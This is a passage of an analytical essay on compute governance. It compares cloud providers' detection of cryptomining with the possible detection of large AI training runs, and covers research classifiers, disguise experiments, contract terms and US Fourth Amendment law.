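In a more recent campaign, intruders worked much faster and had miners running within ten minutes of first access. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes the attacks, which began on November 2, 2025. The campaign used EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, and ECS, which runs software in packages called containers. The intruders had stolen logins with broad administrative powers, and they checked each account's capacity and what the login allowed them to do before they started mining.

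The intruders made little attempt to limit their consumption. They sometimes created more than 50 clusters of containers in a single attack. They also set up 14 groups of virtual machines, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. Some of these groups were set to request GPUs and other chips for machine learning. When the groups had reached their limits, the intruders used up the remaining quota. The mining program in the containers was set to use every processor core.

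AWS engineers discovered the campaign when they noticed similar techniques in several customers' accounts. GuardDuty had flagged contact with mining addresses, logins from unusual places, and requests the users didn't normally make. A newer feature combined these signals into a single critical alert. AWS had an advantage because it could see activity across accounts, while an individual customer would have seen only one of the attacks.

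The intruders put more effort into delaying the cleanup. They turned on a protection against accidental deletion, which victims had to remove before they could shut the machines down. This could also disrupt automated responses. In the thief's formula, T runs until someone stops the machine, so the hours after the detector raises an alarm are as profitable as the hours before it.

AWS calls its detection highly effective but does not say how many customers were affected, how much they lost or how long the miners ran. The container that held the mining software had more than 100,000 downloads, which is a poor guide to the number of victims because one attack could involve many downloads. The campaign was still going on when AWS described it.

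Faster detection can still greatly reduce a thief's earnings. AWS says that customers who follow its recommendations can reduce detection times from days or weeks to minutes, but it does not report how many achieve this. If a customer stopped every miner after ten minutes instead of a week, the thief would earn about a thousandth as much from each machine and could compensate only by breaking into many more accounts.

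### Nvidia's detector for graphics cards

In 2021, miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games, so the company tried to restrict mining through the cards themselves. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the new RTX 3060's drivers, the software a computer uses to operate the card, would recognize specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by around 50%. The company also introduced a separate line of processors for professional miners.

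The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25. In mid-March, Nvidia accidentally released a developer driver that removed the card's limit on Ethereum mining in some configurations, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. A later driver restored the limit, and Nvidia required that driver for cards shipped from mid-May. Nvidia then announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that it was extending the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would be labeled "Lite Hash Rate".

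By August 2021, mining software could recover about 70% of full speed on the cards Nvidia had limited. In May 2022, new software restored full speed on most models. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia removed the limit from its drivers the following month.

Miners therefore took about three months to partly overcome the limit on the labeled cards, and about a year to overcome it fully. The classification problem was not especially hard, because Nvidia only had to recognize one public algorithm on hardware it had designed and could ignore whatever else the customer was doing. The limit failed because people with a strong financial motive found ways around it.

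These miners also had advantages that a cloud customer lacks. They owned the cards and could experiment for as long as they liked. They could see immediately from the mining speed whether an attempt had worked, and once someone succeeded, everyone else could download the result. A cloud provider can keep its detector out of customers' reach and change it without notice. A customer who tries to fool it may learn of a failure only when the provider suspends the account. Nvidia's experience is therefore stronger evidence of weakness in detectors that run on equipment the miner controls than in those that run in a hypervisor or on the provider's network.

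It also provides unusual evidence about miners who pay for their own hardware and electricity. Miners who steal computing power can often accept half speed, but the owners of these cards could lose all their profit to a 50% cut, so they had good reason to look for a way around the limit.

### How common cloud mining remains

If detection had made cloud mining unprofitable, intruders should have moved on to something else. Google's reports give some evidence of whether they did. Peacock's figure, that 86% of compromised machines were mining cryptocurrency, comes from a 2021 report. The sample was only 50 machines, according to AMBCrypto, so the 86% amounts to 43 cases. ITPro's *Compromised Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* (2021) reports that the miner was in place within 22 seconds in 58% of cases, which suggests that a script had installed it.

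Later figures are lower. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024) quotes Google as saying that mining was the aim of 65% of intrusions in the second half of 2023 and nearly 59% in the first half of 2024. The 2024 figure appears to be the latest comparable share. The drop from 86% does not show that mining declined, because the share also falls if other kinds of attack increase.

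Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) breaks down attackers' objectives in a different set of cases, which Google's security subsidiary Mandiant investigated for clients in the second half of 2025. Data theft accounts for 73% of them, and mining does not appear as a category. "Resources co-opting" accounts for 5%, but it covers attackers who used hijacked services to launch further attacks, for example by sending fraudulent text messages. Mining may be underrepresented because a company is more likely to call in outside investigators over stolen data than over a miner it can delete itself.

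The same report shows that mining continues. Intruders were installing XMRig within about 48 hours of a serious flaw in a popular web framework becoming public in December 2025. Google also found that intruders were relying less on weak passwords and more on software flaws, and thinks its stronger default protections may be the reason. If so, defenders have made break-ins harder without stopping them. In *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, Fadilpašić (July 2026) reported that intruders were mining through hijacked AI gateways, the software that connects a company's programs to AI models.

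Thieves now have other ways to make money from a stolen cloud account. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who take over companies' access to AI models and resell it, leaving the victims with bills of more than $100,000 in a day. If this pays better than mining, some thieves will switch even if nobody gets better at detecting miners. A decline in mining would then be weak evidence for premise 4.

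Detection has shortened how long many thieves can mine, forced some to maintain relays or thousands of accounts, and caught those who reused a wallet or connected to a well-known pool. Thieves have kept mining despite years of detection because they can tolerate most of these setbacks. Defenders have been better at limiting how long a miner runs than at making it expensive to hide.

Nobody knows how many miners were never caught. Google's percentages cover only discovered intrusions, and Lang calls the full impact of groups like TeamTNT "unknowable". Better detection could make mining look more common by revealing cases that providers used to miss. Evidence is scarcest for customers who mine at their own expense, because almost all the published investigations are about thieves.

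## Whether AI training is recognizable in the same way

Premise 5 is that AI training is comparable to mining in the trace it leaves, the errors detectors make and how hard they are to evade. Training's computation is less distinctive than mining's, because training shares most of its operations with inference. But its size makes it easier to recognize, since a training run large enough to interest a regulator occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, while someone can mine on a single stolen machine.

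### Two different targets

Training has no identifying calculation like a miner's fixed hash function. Large language models mostly perform matrix multiplications, both during training and when customers chat with them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) reports that these make up more than 90% of the arithmetic.

Training and inference differ in what happens around those multiplications. Both include a forward pass, in which the model processes data. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An optimizer update then changes the weights.

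Training on a text takes about three times as much computation as reading it. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a physical constraint that disguising the workload can't remove. But a provider measures energy and doesn't know how much text the customer has processed. A chip running inference can do as much arithmetic as one in training by reading three times as much text.

Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 configurations that involved no training and calculated how much arithmetic each did for every byte it moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio fell within the range for training. The researchers concluded that a detector has to look at how the readings change over time.

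A training run also becomes reportable only when its total computation passes a threshold, and its last step is much like its first. To apply the rule, a provider has to know what the customer is doing, which machines were used for the same run, and in which weeks.

Reinforcement learning can consist largely of inference, because the model has to generate its attempts at each task. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, reports that generating the attempts can take 70% of the computing resources, and that one round typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion weights. The proportion varies with the model, the task and the length of the attempts, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

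A detector that examines 30 seconds of such a run may correctly classify that sample as pure inference. A provider that monitored the run for days could still detect the weight updates between periods of inference. But if the developer generates the attempts on separate machines, those machines may never do any training.

Training methods also change. Heim and colleagues warn that the signature of a large run depends on the model's design, the training algorithm and the hardware, so providers would have to keep updating their classifiers. Mining algorithms change in public, but AI companies don't need to publish their training methods, and a provider might first encounter a new one in a customer's run. AI training also has no counterpart to the mining pool, which an investigator can probe to confirm a suspicion.

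### What the size of a run gives away

A customer can disguise a computation but can't easily hide from the provider how many chips they rent. Heim and colleagues consider it difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify billing records, such as the type of hardware and the hours of use.

They estimate that performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 34% of their theoretical peak. That was the reporting threshold in the US order that President Trump rescinded. The estimate looks too high. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and there are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days. The number of chips needed is therefore:

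10^26 / (990 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000) ≈ 38,200

With 60,000 chips, the run would take about 57 days. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 3,800 chips running for 90 days. Faster chips reduce these numbers in proportion, so a provider would have to revise any limit based on the number of chips.

The chips also need fast connections to one another, which the provider has to install. Heim and colleagues expect a large run to have several other recognizable features:

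- fairly constant use of the chips
- regular patterns of communication between them
- little traffic to and from the internet

Size alone is not enough, since a company that serves a popular chatbot may also rent thousands of chips.

Heim and colleagues therefore propose to combine size with other evidence:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, at a reasonable cost and speed.
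2. It runs or simulates different workloads on each configuration and collects labeled measurements.
3. It uses these measurements to set simple thresholds or train a classifier.
4. It verifies the identity of any customer who wants such a configuration, and asks what they intend to run.
5. It checks the customer's answer with the classifier and investigates further if the result is uncertain.

The declaration in the fourth step makes the classifier's job easier. An honest developer tells the provider about the training run, so the classifier matters mainly for customers who say they are doing something else. The provider can also compare each customer's measurements with a specific claim, instead of considering every possible use of a GPU. Mining detectors rarely have this advantage, because intruders and fraudsters don't declare what they plan to run.

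False alarms would then mostly affect customers who truthfully declared inference. Heim and colleagues have reason to worry about these customers when they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a cruder test that uses thresholds instead of trying to recognize training. It sets one threshold each for a job's total computation, its computation per second and the speed of the connections between its machines. The test classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can only add activity, so it can't bring a large run below the thresholds.

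This would make a large run hard to miss, but it would also flag a lot of inference. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations, which about 380 H100s would reach in 90 days on the assumptions above. They accept the extra flags because they assume that an unnecessary inspection is a small burden. To catch a run split across several providers, they would have the providers report large jobs to a central body, which could add them up.

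### The MIT Supercloud result

Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 result to show that classifiers can recognize workloads. The result was an accuracy of 95% on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, but it concerned a different question.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released measurements of 3,430 labeled jobs running well-known neural networks for images, text and graphs on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. The challenge was to identify from the GPU readings which of 26 networks each job had used. All the labeled jobs were training jobs, so a classifier could score 100% without being able to tell training from inference.

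Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) reached the 95% in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*. They divided each recording into equal stretches and gave the classifier the average or the variability of seven readings in each stretch, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their test may have been easier than it sounds because of how they divided the data. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings, which they assigned at random to the training and test sets. Two recordings from the same job could therefore end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set, and the classifier could recognize the job rather than the type of network.

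The experiment showed that a few simple readings reveal a lot about what a GPU is doing. Heim and colleagues also caution that researchers produced most of the data in this field themselves, using more uniform software and hardware than a commercial cloud would have.

### Telling training from inference

Rahman and Tajdari's experiment is a much better test of premise 5, because it asks directly whether a GPU is training a model. They used nine readings that any recent Nvidia GPU provides without slowing down:

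- how busy the processor and the memory are
- how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- traffic to and from the rest of the computer

They collected these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200 data-center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as rendering, scientific simulation and mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the GPU was doing.

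They calculated 166 features from each 30-second window. Most are simple statistics, such as the average power draw, but some describe rhythm, such as how closely the power draw resembles that of a few seconds earlier. They gave these features to a random forest, the same type of classifier that Gangwal and colleagues used to detect mining. They also designed a two-stage version, which first decides whether the GPU is doing AI work and then whether that work is training. The second stage uses only the pattern over time and ignores absolute levels of power and memory, which depend on the model and the chip.

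The classifier labeled 98.2% of the windows correctly. Its recall was 98.9% and its false-positive rate was 3.06%. Its precision was 97.4% in a sample where most runs were training.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When they left one GPU model out of the training data and tested the classifier on undisguised runs from that model, it was at least 99.4% accurate, whichever model they left out. This depended on training on a variety of chips. Classifiers trained on a single consumer card were often less than 50% accurate on data-center chips. Gangwal and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they applied a mining signature from one processor to another.

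Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on new undisguised runs, provided the classifier was trained on runs from the same GPU model. This is hard to reconcile with the false-positive rate of 3.06%, which means the classifier got some of the inference and non-AI runs wrong, even though all of them were undisguised. The two tests may have used different training data. If so, teaching a classifier to recognize disguised training may make it more likely to mislabel other work as training, and a provider would have to balance false positives against missed training runs.

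### Disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognize them, ending up with 20 families of disguises. The table gives the share of disguised training detected by classifiers that had learned only from ordinary work and by classifiers that had also learned from disguises other than the one in the test.

| Kind of disguise | Trained on ordinary work only | Trained on other disguises |
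|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the GPU is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combinations on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | 72–100% | at least 99.6% |
| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | not measured | 43–87% |

The left-hand column shows the risk of training a detector only on honest customers. Some simple disguises defeated that classifier almost completely. Training it on other disguises helped a great deal, and training it on examples of the same disguise let it detect that disguise every time.

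Mining is easier to detect than training in one respect. Miners share their programs and security companies collect them, so a detector's developers can obtain examples of most tricks for hiding mining. An AI company that disguises its training has no reason to show anyone how, and might need the disguise only once. The right-hand column is therefore the better guide to what a provider should expect.

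The hardest disguises came from the last round, in which the evader could study the previous round's classifier for weaknesses. That classifier's detection rate fell as low as 6%. After retraining on other disguises, the classifier still caught only 43% of the most difficult family. But this family used a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of an existing model. Developers don't normally train large models from scratch that way, so this result is less relevant to a run of 10^26 operations than the others are. For the disguises that trained the full model, average detection was 87%.

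A cloud provider can also keep its AI training classifier secret, as it can with a mining detector. Rahman and Tajdari call the last round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator.

The result for several GPUs is encouraging because very large training runs need more than one chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it to the traffic between GPUs, which follows a distinctive pattern in training. However, none of the nine readings measures traffic over Nvidia's direct connections between GPUs, so the classifier must have relied on indirect effects, such as pauses while the chips wait for data.

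### From eight GPUs to a data center

Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight GPUs at once, and all their experiments together took about 117 GPU-hours. A training run of 10^26 operations on 38,200 chips, nearly 5,000 times as many, would take some 82 million GPU-hours. They also chose the workloads themselves and did not test an inference service with many simultaneous users, which is probably the most common innocent use of a large cluster. They did not test chips from other makers, such as Google, or disguises that rewrite the low-level programs running on the GPU.

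More chips might make training easier to recognize. In most large runs, the chips work in step, calculating and then exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. If the power use of N chips rises and falls together, the total swing is N times that of one chip, while independent fluctuations would add up to only about √N times as much. With 38,200 chips, working in step makes the swing nearly 200 times larger than it would be if they fluctuated independently.

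Mining produces no such regular pattern, because the machines in a pool don't wait for one another. In this respect, a large training run may be more conspicuous than a large mining operation.

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector to find this beat in the readings of a single power meter for a whole facility. The difficulty is that the beat speeds up and slows down, for example when one chip overheats and all the others have to wait for it. Their method follows the beat as it changes:

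1. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, and compares each with the median.
3. It looks for the path through the 36 frames that stays on the strongest frequencies. A path loses points for every jump to another frequency, so it scores well only if the beat changes gradually.
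4. It raises an alarm if the path's average score is higher than 99% of the scores from periods when the main workload is inference.

In simulations where the facility did not disguise its training, the method detected at least 96% of the five-minute windows in which training was running. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 settings in all. The method still detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. The main exception was varying the amount of work in each training step, which makes the beat less regular. The most effective version of this disguise hid 73% of the windows. When they combined the windows over a full day, they detected 87% of the disguised runs, but most of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection however long the monitoring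 lasted.

All of this evidence comes from simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they had to devise the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with a real facility. The method also assumes that the chips work in step at roughly the expected speed, which might not hold for reinforcement learning with rounds that last many minutes.

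A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the regular swings in power draw without slowing the training. This is a serious weakness of power monitoring if the developer owns the data center, but a customer who rents chips in someone else's data center cannot install a battery there.

A power meter is less useful for measuring the size of a run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson et al., 2026) concludes that a given amount of energy only weakly limits how much computation an operator can do when trying to hide it. For a cloud provider, billing records are a better starting point.

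### Who controls the readings

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the readings are genuine. For cloud customers, they assume more specifically that the customer controls the software it runs but not the provider's operating system or hypervisor.

This leaves out a common arrangement, in which the provider assigns a whole GPU to a customer's virtual machine. The nine readings come from the GPU through its driver, the software that operates it. In this arrangement, the driver runs inside the virtual machine and the customer controls it, so the provider's hypervisor may have no way to get the readings itself. An agent inside the machine could collect them, but the customer could turn it off or alter what it reports.

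Whether providers can get the same nine readings another way is an open question. Monfared and colleagues point out that virtualization obscures low-level measurements, and that someone with full control of the computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Heim and colleagues found that some providers already collect detailed GPU measurements, but that doesn't show they can when the customer runs the driver and refuses to cooperate. The problem is smaller for services where the provider runs the driver and the customer only submits jobs.

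One solution is to measure from outside. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the GPU trained or ran 17 language models and during 25 other workloads, including idling. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

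The best clue was the optimizer update, which inference doesn't have. The GPU spends much of the update waiting for memory, so its power draw briefly drops.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, testing their classifier on each one after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which mixed light fine-tuning with a lot of inference. Detection rose to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect the dip in power during the update. But they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, and a different disguise might hide the dip.

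Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single GPU, and their inference runs covered only the stage in which a model processes a prompt, not the one in which it generates an answer. Still, the experiment suggests a provider could do without the driver. They see the need for physical access as the main drawback for an outside inspector, but a cloud provider already owns the machines. It would have to buy thousands of sensors or settle for coarser measurements of whole servers.

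An external power meter can also reveal some disguises that don't show up in GPU readings. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one of their computers into a power meter during 49 runs. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU's own reading. Some disguises widened that gap to between 180 and 230 watts because they kept the main processor busy.

Monfared and colleagues instead borrow a technique from mining. An inspector sends the GPU a puzzle like those used in proof of work and measures how long the answer takes. If the GPU is secretly doing something else, the answer should arrive late. This can indicate that a GPU is busy even when its own readings are unreliable, but it doesn't distinguish training from inference. Solving the puzzles also uses computing time the customer is paying for.

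### What disguise costs a developer

Unlike a cryptojacker, a developer pays for the extra GPU-hours needed to disguise a training run. If the disguise cuts training speed by a fraction p, the run needs 1/(1 − p) times as many GPU-hours. At half speed, a run of 82 million GPU-hours would need about 165 million. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the cost would rise from about $165 million to $330 million.

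Gargiulo and Kulp measured losses of 28% to 69% for their four disguises, which would raise that bill to about $230 million to $540 million. Most of that money would be wasted, because their classifier still detected three of the four disguises almost every time.

Kimpson and colleagues found a different kind of drawback. Varying the work in each step did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of data. The version that hid 73% of the windows needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after tuning. Another version hid fewer windows and needed 267% more. These figures come from training a very small language model, with 30 million weights, and the extra computation needed for a large one could be higher or lower.

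Rahman and Tajdari say that disguise would be uneconomical for the largest models, but they leave measuring the cost of the hardest disguises to future work. Their argument is plausible for most companies. A disguised run takes longer or needs more chips, and either makes it more prominent in the billing records. A developer running at half efficiency would have to rent about 76,000 chips instead of 38,200 to finish in the same 90 days. A company in a close race with its competitors may also lose more from the delay than from the higher bill.

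Delay alone wouldn't make a disguised run impossible. Seferis and Fist assume that developers will spend at most about 18 months on a run. Even with the 267% penalty, a 90-day run would take about 330 days on the same chips.

Whether a developer pays the extra cost depends on what it would lose by being honest. Few companies would spend $165 million to avoid paperwork, but one might do so to avoid a ban on a model that it expected to earn billions. A developer backed by a government may care much more about secrecy than about the cost. It may also have its own data centers, where no cloud provider could notice the training.

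## Who may look, and what follows from a flag

Premise 6 is that providers have comparable authority and motive to look for AI training and for mining. A provider can deal with mining by itself. It bans mining in its contract, finds the miner and suspends the account, usually to save its own money or a customer's. Training a large model breaks no such ban and brings in revenue, so a provider that looked for it would mostly be doing so for a government. In the US, that could make the search harder to defend in court.

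### What the contracts forbid

The three dominant cloud providers all restrict mining in their terms:

- AWS, in terms dated May 11, 2026, forbids customers to use its services "to mine cryptocurrency" or to let their own users do so.
- Microsoft lists "to mine cryptocurrency" among its prohibited uses, right after spamming and distributing malware.
- Google, in its English terms of August 2020, forbids mining "without Google's prior written approval". A later Japanese version of Google's terms keeps this exception.

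The AWS ban has no exception, although AWS has published guidance on how to apply for written approval. The ban may be newer than the guidance, or AWS may still make exceptions in individual contracts.

Microsoft's ban used to be looser. The clause that took effect on December 1, 2022, quoted in BetaNews' *Microsoft slaps cryptomining ban on Azure users*, allowed mining with Microsoft's written approval. According to TechSpot, Microsoft would consider approval only for testing and research on security detections. The current clause doesn't mention approval.

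Google's 2020 terms normally give customers 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable use policy, but Google may immediately suspend anyone who breaches the section that contains the mining ban. Microsoft promises reasonable notice unless it believes it has to suspend the service at once. AWS usually gives customers two business days to remove content that breaks its terms, but doesn't have to give notice if the content may disrupt or threaten its services.

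The contracts also give providers some authority to investigate. Google reserves the right to review customers' applications and data when it suspects a breach of its acceptable use policy. AWS can ask customers for information about their content to check their compliance with the agreement.

These terms do not generally prohibit training an AI model. However, with some exceptions, Microsoft bars customers from using the output of its generative AI services to train models that do much the same as a Microsoft AI service. This restriction protects Microsoft from competition and applies regardless of the size of the training run. Google and Microsoft also use automated tools to look for abuse of their AI services, but those tools monitor people who use the provider's models, not customers who train their own on rented machines.

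A customer can still break the rules by lying about training. AWS requires customers to give accurate information when they ask for higher usage limits. If a customer got thousands of GPUs by claiming to run a chatbot and then trained a model on them, they would be in breach, even though AWS allows training. A provider that wanted to classify workloads could use such a clause to justify checking whether customers' declarations are true. This authority is narrower than a general right to look for training, and it depends on the provider having asked customers what they plan to run.

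### Why providers look for miners without being told to

Providers' first concern is to avoid paying for their users' mining. A Japanese developer's post, *GCPのFree Trialでは暗号通貨の採掘が禁止されている* (February 2017), quoted a ban on mining in the terms of Google's free trial.

Providers also want to protect customers whose accounts have been hijacked. According to BetaNews, Microsoft said its 2022 rule was partly meant to limit the damage that fraud does to customers' subscriptions. Blockworks' *Google now offering $1M crypto mining attack protection* cites a September 2022 Google report in which intruders were mining in 65% of cases involving compromised cloud accounts. Some customers pay the provider to look for mining, as with Google's premium security service, which includes a guarantee against mining costs. When Google launched the guarantee, one of its directors said the company felt "confident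 in our ability to prevent crypto mining" (Weiss, 2023).

None of these reasons applies to a developer who pays for a large training run. A run of 10^26 operations might bring the provider about $165 million. There is no victim to warn, and the customer already knows what the machines are doing. The provider could also lose one of its best customers to a competitor by asking too many questions.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI services that may compete with their cloud customers' products, so a developer may not want them to know how many chips a training run uses, how long it lasts or how often it fails. AWS promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data identified with the customer's account, to compete with the customer's products, which suggests that customers consider both sensitive. A developer might therefore object to workload classification even if the provider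 never read any code or training data.

Providers do have some reasons to look. They need to plan capacity and catch customers who won't pay, and they may worry about their reputation if a customer uses their machines to build something dangerous. Egan and Heim note that Microsoft has called for rules that would require identity checks for powerful AI. A provider could sensibly support such a law without wanting to act alone, because if it were the only company questioning its largest customers, they could move to another. A law that binds every provider in the country removes much of that risk.

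### What the 2024 proposal asked providers to know

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers' training runs. According to Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a Note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, a provider would have had to disclose that a run took place and give the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

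The proposal covered a model only if it met two conditions. First, it had to match the technical description of a "dual-use foundation model" (a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights) or meet other technical criteria. Second, it had to have capabilities that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal's examples included deceiving people into giving up information, overwhelming websites with traffic and generating misinformation.

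A provider might use the size of the run to estimate whether a customer meets the first condition, but measurements of power or traffic would not help with the second. The draft did not explain how to judge a model's capabilities and left that to the Secretary of Commerce.

The draft was also less demanding in that it did not require providers to monitor or scan for training. Lu reads it as requiring a report only when the provider knows that a foreign customer is training such a model. This avoids some legal problems, but it also gives providers a reason not to look. Building a good classifier would give them more to report, and if they never looked, they could truthfully say that they knew of nothing.

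On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the training reports. The proposal's identity checks rested on a separate order from his first term. Lu's Note, published in fall 2025, still calls the rule a draft.

A California bill introduced in February 2024 also used a computing threshold, in this case to decide which models needed additional testing and due diligence. The governor vetoed it.

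### When a company's search becomes the government's

Lu examines what could happen if US law went further and made providers look for dangerous training. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and Lu's analysis of it runs as follows:

1. The amendment does not restrict private companies. A company may search a customer's files for its own reasons, even where the police would need a warrant, and the government may rely on what the company found.
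2. A company that searches mainly to help the government may become the government's agent. Its search then has to meet the same standard as a police search.
3. An independent business purpose counts against treating the company as an agent.
4. Even after a private search, the government may not go beyond what the company already discovered.

The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for the second step, so lower courts have developed several. Some courts ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or itself. Others ask whether the government compelled the search, whether the company cooperated with the government, or whether the company performed a public function.

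Most of Lu's examples concern online services that scan for child sexual abuse material. US law requires these services to report any they find but does not require them to search. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that the duty to report did not make Google a government agent, because no law compelled it to scan its customers' files. In *United States v. Bebris*, another appeals court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform.

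Extending this reasoning to mining goes beyond Lu's Note but seems fairly safe. A provider that scans for miners is protecting its revenue, machines and customers, and enforcing its own terms. It can suspend the account without involving the police. If it did give the police what it found, a court would probably treat the scan as a private search.

Looking for AI training is much harder to justify in this way. Lu found no public indication that the leading providers examine the details of models customers train, though they do monitor how customers use resources, for purposes such as performance and security. If a provider began examining models only after a new law told it to, it would struggle to argue that it was acting for its own reasons. It could point to its acceptable use policy, which forbids various harmful activities, but a court might ask why the policy had never led to such searches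 before.

The lack of a commercial motive is therefore a legal problem as well as a practical one. A provider that already classified workloads to plan capacity or prevent fraud would be in a stronger legal position than one that started in response to a law. Interviews by Heim and colleagues suggest that some providers may already do so.

### What the government may do with an automated flag

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether government agents go beyond a company's private search when they open material that its software flagged but no employee viewed. In cases about child abuse images, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits found that agents had done so, while the Fifth and Sixth found that they had not. The Sixth relied on a finding that Google's system was reliable enough that the agents learned nothing new by looking.

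That reliability came from matching files against known images by their hash values. A training classifier might instead flag a customer because of the rhythm of the GPUs' power draw, from which the provider learns only that the customer is probably training something. An investigator who then opened the customer's files would learn far more, including what the model was, what data went into it and perhaps what it was for.

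Errors further weaken the government's position. In the earlier example of 200 large customers, about a fifth of the flags were wrong. The government would struggle to argue that opening the wrongly flagged customers' files merely confirmed what the provider already knew.

A provider could have an employee investigate each flag before telling the government. Lu points out that the provider would then need business reasons for the review that are independent of helping the government. The more carefully it investigates to produce a useful report, the more it may look like a government agent.

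The 2024 draft rule covered only foreign customers, and foreigners outside the US may not be able to rely on the Fourth Amendment. Fourth Amendment questions would matter more for a rule that also covered American companies.

### Usage records and content

The government may not need to show that a provider acted privately if the customer has no protected interest in the information. Under the US third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business, but distinguished them from the conversation.

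Lu makes a similar distinction for cloud computing. Records of how much computing a customer bought and used, and which resources they set up, probably fall outside the Fourth Amendment, but encrypted content probably remains protected. Courts have not settled whether people can reasonably expect privacy for data they store in the cloud, but Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data have deliberately concealed it, much as if they had locked it in a box. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, comparing encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, which the amendment has not traditionally protected.

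This favors detectors that use telemetry. A provider that scanned memory for AI software would be reading content, while one that counted GPU-hours would be using an ordinary business record. Detailed telemetry is harder to classify. A month's bill shows how many chips a customer rented, but power readings taken every second may reveal whether the customer was training a model, when the run failed and how the customer changed the method afterward.

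Two Supreme Court cases that Lu discusses suggest that calling something a measurement may not always exempt it from the legal limits on searches. In *Kyllo v. United States*, the Court held that police conducted a search when they used a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house. In *Carpenter v. United States*, it protected phone-location records even though a phone company had collected them, partly because they revealed so much about a person's life.

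Neither case settles the question for GPUs. *Kyllo* depended mainly on the special protection US law gives the home. The other case involved phones, which people can hardly avoid carrying, whereas a company chooses to rent a data center. A provider also owns the machines it measures. Still, customers could cite both cases, and their argument would be stronger against months of detailed readings than against a total on an invoice.

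A provider could also argue that customers agreed to searches by accepting its terms. Courts are divided on this too. A federal court in California found that a customer had consented to Microsoft's scans of stored files by accepting terms that allowed them. In *United States v. Warshak*, however, an appeals court held that an internet company's contractual right to access emails did not end the customer's expectation of privacy.

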